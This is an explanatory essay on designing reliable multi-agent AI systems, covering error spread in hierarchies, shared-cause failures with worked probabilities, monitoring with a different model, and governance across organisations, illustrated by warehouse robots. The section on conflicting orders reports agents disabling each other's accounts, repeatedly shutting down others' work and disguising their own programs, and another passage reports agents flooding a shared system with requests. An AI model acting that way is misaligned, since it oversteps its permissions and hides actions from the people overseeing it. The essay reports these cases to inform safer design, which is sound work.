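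The size of the hierarchy's advantage is uncertain. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old. Two of the six systems did only programming, the task in which errors did the most damage, and neither was hierarchical. The faulty agent was always a subordinate, such as a debater, and never the judge. Xie and colleagues tested errors in two systems in which workers report to a manager. An error that began with the manager reached every agent in both systems, while one that began with a worker reached only 9.7 per cent of agents in one system and 15.9 per cent in the other.

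A designer can combine both kinds of protection. For a decision that could hurt somebody, the deciding agent should receive at least two answers, produced separately and sent over separate links. If one is missing, the agent requests it again. If they disagree, it chooses the cautious action. Two answers can reveal a disagreement, but settling it by vote takes at least three, and the Byzantine bound requires more if an agent might send different answers to different receivers. The agents that take orders from the deciding agent also need their own limits on what it can order, because nobody above it will catch its mistakes.

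In the more vulnerable teams, the faulty-agent study also tested telling every agent to challenge what it received and adding an inspector to review and correct messages. Together, these two remedies recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the lost performance.

### When two channels fail together

A second path or a second opinion helps only if it doesn't fail along with the first. Two channels that each fail 1 per cent of the time, independently, both fail in $0.01 \times 0.01$ of cases, or 0.01 per cent. If a tenth of each channel's failures have a shared cause, the chance that both fail is

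$$P = \beta p + \bigl((1-\beta)p\bigr)^2 = 0.1 \times 0.01 + (0.9 \times 0.01)^2 \approx 0.0011$$

That is 0.11 per cent, or 11 times as often. Here $p$ is the failure rate of one channel and $\beta$ is the shared portion, which safety engineers call the beta factor. The table extends the calculation to a third channel, assuming that a shared cause makes all three fail.

| Shared portion of failures | Both of two channels fail | All of three channels fail |
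|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.020% | 0.010% |
| 10% | 0.108% | 0.100% |
| 50% | 0.503% | 0.500% |

If 10 per cent of failures affect every channel at once, adding a third channel improves reliability by less than 10 per cent. Reducing the shared portion to 1 per cent makes two channels more than five times as reliable, so money for a third radio would be better spent on giving the second radio its own power supply.

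A designer can use tests or logs to estimate what portion of failures the two channels share. If the channels are independent, the second should fail in about 1 of every 100 cases where the first fails. If it fails in 1 of every 9, roughly a tenth of the failures are shared. This estimate requires many recorded failures, so it helps to inject faults into whatever the channels have in common, such as a clock, a prompt or a software update.

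For language-model agents, an error in a shared input can do far more damage than one bad message, and adding agents gives little protection against it. When Yu and colleagues put an error into the input that all agents received, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, averaged over the six structures. The same kind of error at a single agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. In one case, the accuracy of a team whose agents exchanged messages freely fell from 38 to 8 per cent.

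Agents built on the same model may also make the same choice without any wrong input. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started together gave their separate copies of the work the same name. In another, agents sharing a limited system all tried to get their jobs through by sending requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Warehouse robots using the same model could all choose the same detour around aisle 4 and block the detour. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because they will have different histories and often different makers, but robots bought together and given the same prompt would have neither.

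Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the model monitoring a group of agents should always differ from the one the agents use, and ideally come from another family, because copies of one model can fail together. Mixing models may not improve the work itself. Kim and colleagues found that mixed teams under an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. A sensible arrangement is to use the best model for the task and a different one to check its work.

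### Correct orders that conflict

Agents can cause harm even when each one follows its orders exactly, if those orders are incompatible. Anthropic had three copies of a model rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. The agents treated each other's changes as sabotage. They disabled accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised their own programs to keep them safe.

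With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. More capable models were not consistently more peaceful, since Mythos models often locked the others out before negotiating. The test gave every agent enough access to do this, so the results show what can happen in a badly protected system but are weak evidence of how often it would happen elsewhere.

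The system lacked a message reporting that somebody else had a different order for the same thing, although no message between the agents was faulty at the start. In the warehouse, one planner might order robot A to store a pallet in aisle 2 while another orders robot B to take it to dock 3. The designer can prevent the conflict by leasing each pallet to one planner at a time and sending any second order to a person. No planner should be able to switch off another or change its access.

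### Agents run by different organisations

All these measures assume that somebody can impose them on every agent. That is no longer true when a supplier's agent books a delivery with the warehouse's agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by the least amount of common governance that the agents can rely on:

| Governance | Warehouse example | What the warehouse can impose |
|---|---|---|
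| Singular: one organisation governs every agent | It owns the planner, the map service and the robots | Formats, checks, tests and access limits throughout |
| Federated: several organisations agree on rules | A supplier's agent books docks through a shared platform | The agreed rules, and checks on its own side |
| Open: no central authority | An unknown carrier's agent asks for a dock over the internet | Checks on its own side only |

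They warn that failures can arise between agents, outside any single organisation's controls. Tiberio Caetano, who co-wrote the report, had made the general point in a 2025 announcement by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources: "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents." For example, the supplier's agent might report "dock 3 is free" when its booking ends, while the warehouse's planner takes "free" to mean that nobody is standing there. Each company could test its own agents thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

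Under federated governance, the companies can agree on what "free" means, which units and time zone to use, how to report errors and who may halt the exchange. They can also test the link together by injecting faults from both sides. However, Reid and colleagues point out that the companies' incentives may diverge. For example, a supplier that pays for every minute its lorry waits has a reason to report a dock as ready before it is.

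Shared causes are also harder to find when the agents belong to different companies. The supplier's agent and the carrier's may use the same model or the same traffic service, and the warehouse may have no way to tell. It should treat their matching reports as coming from one source unless it knows that the evidence is separate.

Anthropic notes that people have institutions that keep trust conditional, such as reputations, courts and peer review, and that agents don't yet have equivalents. A shared platform could partly fill this gap by recording how often each agent's reports proved wrong. No company could build such a record alone, because each sees only its own dealings. But the record wouldn't help anyone judge a new agent, or one whose owner had replaced its model the day before.

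In the open case, the warehouse can still decide which actions an outside message can start. The carrier's agent may request a dock and give an arrival time, but it can't command the robots. Because its reports are unverified, they can cause robot B to stop but can't send it to a dock.
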